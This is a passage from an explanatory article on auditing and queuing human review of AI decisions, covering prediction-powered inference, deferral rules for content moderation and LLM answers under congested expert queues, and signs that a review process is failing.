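- People must label a random sample of the same items, or one with known selection probabilities. The 120 riskiest corrections won't do.
- As with any test set, the team must not have trained or adjusted the checker on the audited items.
- The same version of the checker must judge the sample and the rest.
- The human labels must be right. If auditors miss 20% of errors, prediction-powered inference estimates what those auditors would have said about every item, so the result still needs the correction for misses.

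Most recent applications evaluate AI systems. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the method to judge ranked results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) compares language models with one another. It notes that most earlier work assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on previous answers, whereas its method lets those answers influence which pair of models people compare next. A review team that shifts audits toward the places where it last found errors needs such a method, or at least weights that reflect each change in the sampling.

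### Learning while the queue is full

An audit takes a fixed share of review capacity, but a system could instead decide for each item whether getting a label is worth a slot in the review queue. Lykouris and Weng study this decision for content moderation in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*. When a post arrives, the platform knows its type but not whether it is harmful. The AI keeps or removes the post, the system decides whether to queue it for review, and reviewers reverse the AI's decision if it was wrong. A harmful post that the AI kept does damage for as long as it stays up, including while it waits for review.

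Neither extreme works. Suppose one post arrives each minute and the reviewer needs two minutes for each. If the platform sends nothing to review, it wastes the reviewer. If it sends everything, the queue grows until most reviews come too late to matter. Lykouris and Weng's rule for the case where the platform knows how harmful each type tends to be is to admit a post if:

β × expected harm per period without review × periods the post stays up ≥ posts of that type already waiting

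The factor β balances the harm from unreviewed posts against the harm from delay. With a single type of post that stays up for 900 periods, the formula sets β at 1/30. If leaving such a post to the AI causes 0.4 units of harm per period, the system admits new posts while no more than 12 are waiting. Reviewers then work on the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed, starting with the oldest post.

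The guarantee limits how much more harm Lykouris and Weng's rule can cause than an idealised plan that has the same review capacity, knows the arrival rates and loses nothing to waiting within a limited time window. In the worst case, the extra harm from a fixed threshold grows in proportion to how long posts stay up, while the extra harm from their rule grows only with the square root of that time. If posts stayed up 100 times as long, the guaranteed limit would rise about tenfold. They also prove that no fixed rule of the same general kind can improve on the square root.

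In practice, the platform has to learn how harmful each type is, and its only labels come from reviews. A common approach in machine learning is *optimism*, which here means assuming the highest harm consistent with the data, so that poorly understood types get into the queue. Lykouris and Weng give an example where this fails. Text posts are harmful half the time and stay up for a long time. Videos are harmful 95% of the time, but they stay up for a ninety-sixth as long and first appear when the queue is already full of text. Because the text queue is always longer, reviewers almost certainly never open a video. Without labels showing that videos are harmful, the system leaves them up.

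They therefore combine optimism with *selective sampling*, which requests labels for types of posts the system is still unsure how to classify. In the video example, such a request helps only if reviewers can handle it before the text posts. In simulations based on online comments, the full algorithm made substantially fewer mistakes than existing moderation practice. The theory assumes that reviewers are always right and that the platform knows how long each type of post stays up and how quickly reviewers can judge it.

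### Deferring to congested experts

Saketos and colleagues study a simpler decision with a more realistic benchmark. A language model answers each query with a confidence level, such as how many of 20 attempts gave the same answer. The system either accepts the answer or sends the query to experts, whose queue has a maximum length. It incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it accepts, each review and each round that a query waits. If the model's accuracy at every confidence level were known, the best policy would be a threshold that changes with the queue, like Wang and Rachev's.

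Those accuracies are unknown at first, so the KL-PBD algorithm applies that policy to the lowest accuracies that are still plausible. Over 100,000 queries, it treats ten correct answers out of ten at one confidence level as an accuracy of only 25%, and a hundred out of a hundred as 87%.

The guarantee bounds *regret*, the extra loss compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies and faces the same queue. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, so a hundred times as many queries lead to about ten times as much regret, and the regret per query shrinks. If the true accuracies aren't close to the points where the best decision changes, regret grows only logarithmically. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

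They tested the algorithm, KL-PBD, on maths and medical questions answered by small versions of Qwen, Alibaba's language model. They compared it with a "greedy" version that used the average accuracy in the reviews so far instead of the lowest plausible accuracy. Across 100,000 medical questions, the greedy version's average regret for one model was equivalent to 2,237 wrong answers, compared with 100 for KL-PBD. On one set of maths questions, the greedy version's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs. It was higher in runs where the greedy version relied on the model too soon and so sent fewer queries to the experts.

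KL-PBD's caution is a disadvantage when the confidence scores are already accurate. In three of the nine tests, trusting the scores led to lower regret than KL-PBD over 100,000 queries. A less cautious variant of KL-PBD had the lowest regret in eight of the nine. On the medical questions, trusting the scores worked badly because one model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its attempts agreed.

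The guarantee depends on the assumptions that the experts never make mistakes and that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once the algorithm has enough evidence to accept answers at some level, it may stop collecting labels there. If a new version of the model then performs worse at that level, nobody finds out. A company that uses such a system still needs a small, ongoing random audit, and it should discard the old evidence when it changes models.

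### Reviews that pay for themselves later

Both algorithms sometimes choose a review that isn't the best immediate use of a reviewer's time. The label from that review may improve hundreds of later decisions, a benefit that ranking by loss prevented per minute leaves out.

Suppose the supplier-payment company starts receiving 100 corrections a day from a new invoice format. The risk score gives each a 2% chance of being wrong, but no one has reviewed any. If the score is right, reviewing 20 of them instead of 20 from group B costs $2,560 in forgone savings. If 30% are wrong, each review prevents $480 of loss, compared with $160 in group B, so moving 60 reviews a day from group B to the new format would gain $19,200 a day. Even if the company thinks there is only a 10% chance that the error rate is that high, the expected gain is $1,920 a day, which exceeds the cost of the 20 reviews within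 two days.

Twenty reviews are enough to tell these two cases apart. At a 30% error rate, reviewers would find about five errors, and at 2% they would most likely find none. If they find two or more, the company should move reviews to the new format. Targeted reviews like these suit gaps the team knows about, such as a new supplier, programming language or model version, while the random audit is for gaps nobody has thought of.

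### Signs that a process is failing

A rising error rate in the random audit is the most direct sign that more errors are getting past review, but it takes time to detect. If the company found four errors in one 20-day period, it would have to find about 13 in the next before chance became an unlikely explanation. The team should therefore investigate every error the audit finds instead of waiting for a trend. Two errors from the same supplier or prompt may reveal a cause long before the overall rate clearly rises.

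The audit rate can also fall because auditors miss more errors. If their detection rate drops from 80% to 40%, they find half as many errors, and the process appears to have improved. The audit rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the catch rate for seeded errors. At two seeded errors a day, it takes 25 working days to collect 50 for each period, and a drop from 40 catches to 30 between periods is just large enough to distinguish from chance. If the seeded catch rate holds steady while audits find more errors, the model or the filter has probably become worse. If the seeded catch rate falls, the team should check workload, fatigue and missing context before changing the model.

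Reversals on appeal reveal the opposite mistake, when reviewers reject something that was right. A supplier may prove that a rejected account number was genuine, or a developer may get a blocked change accepted after a second look. The team should count reversals per 1,000 rejections, because the share of appeals that succeed also depends on who bothers to appeal. Few reversals may mean that reviewers are accurate, or that appeals take so long that people give up. A second person could recheck a random sample of rejections to find out which.

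Faster approvals are the earliest warning that reviewers may be checking less carefully, but the most ambiguous, because a better case file also saves time. The team should compare similar items and separate approvals from rejections. In group A, where half the corrections are wrong and a proper check may include a phone call, a median approval time of 40 seconds would be alarming. If approvals speed up, the company can add more seeded errors for a week or two and see whether reviewers still catch them.
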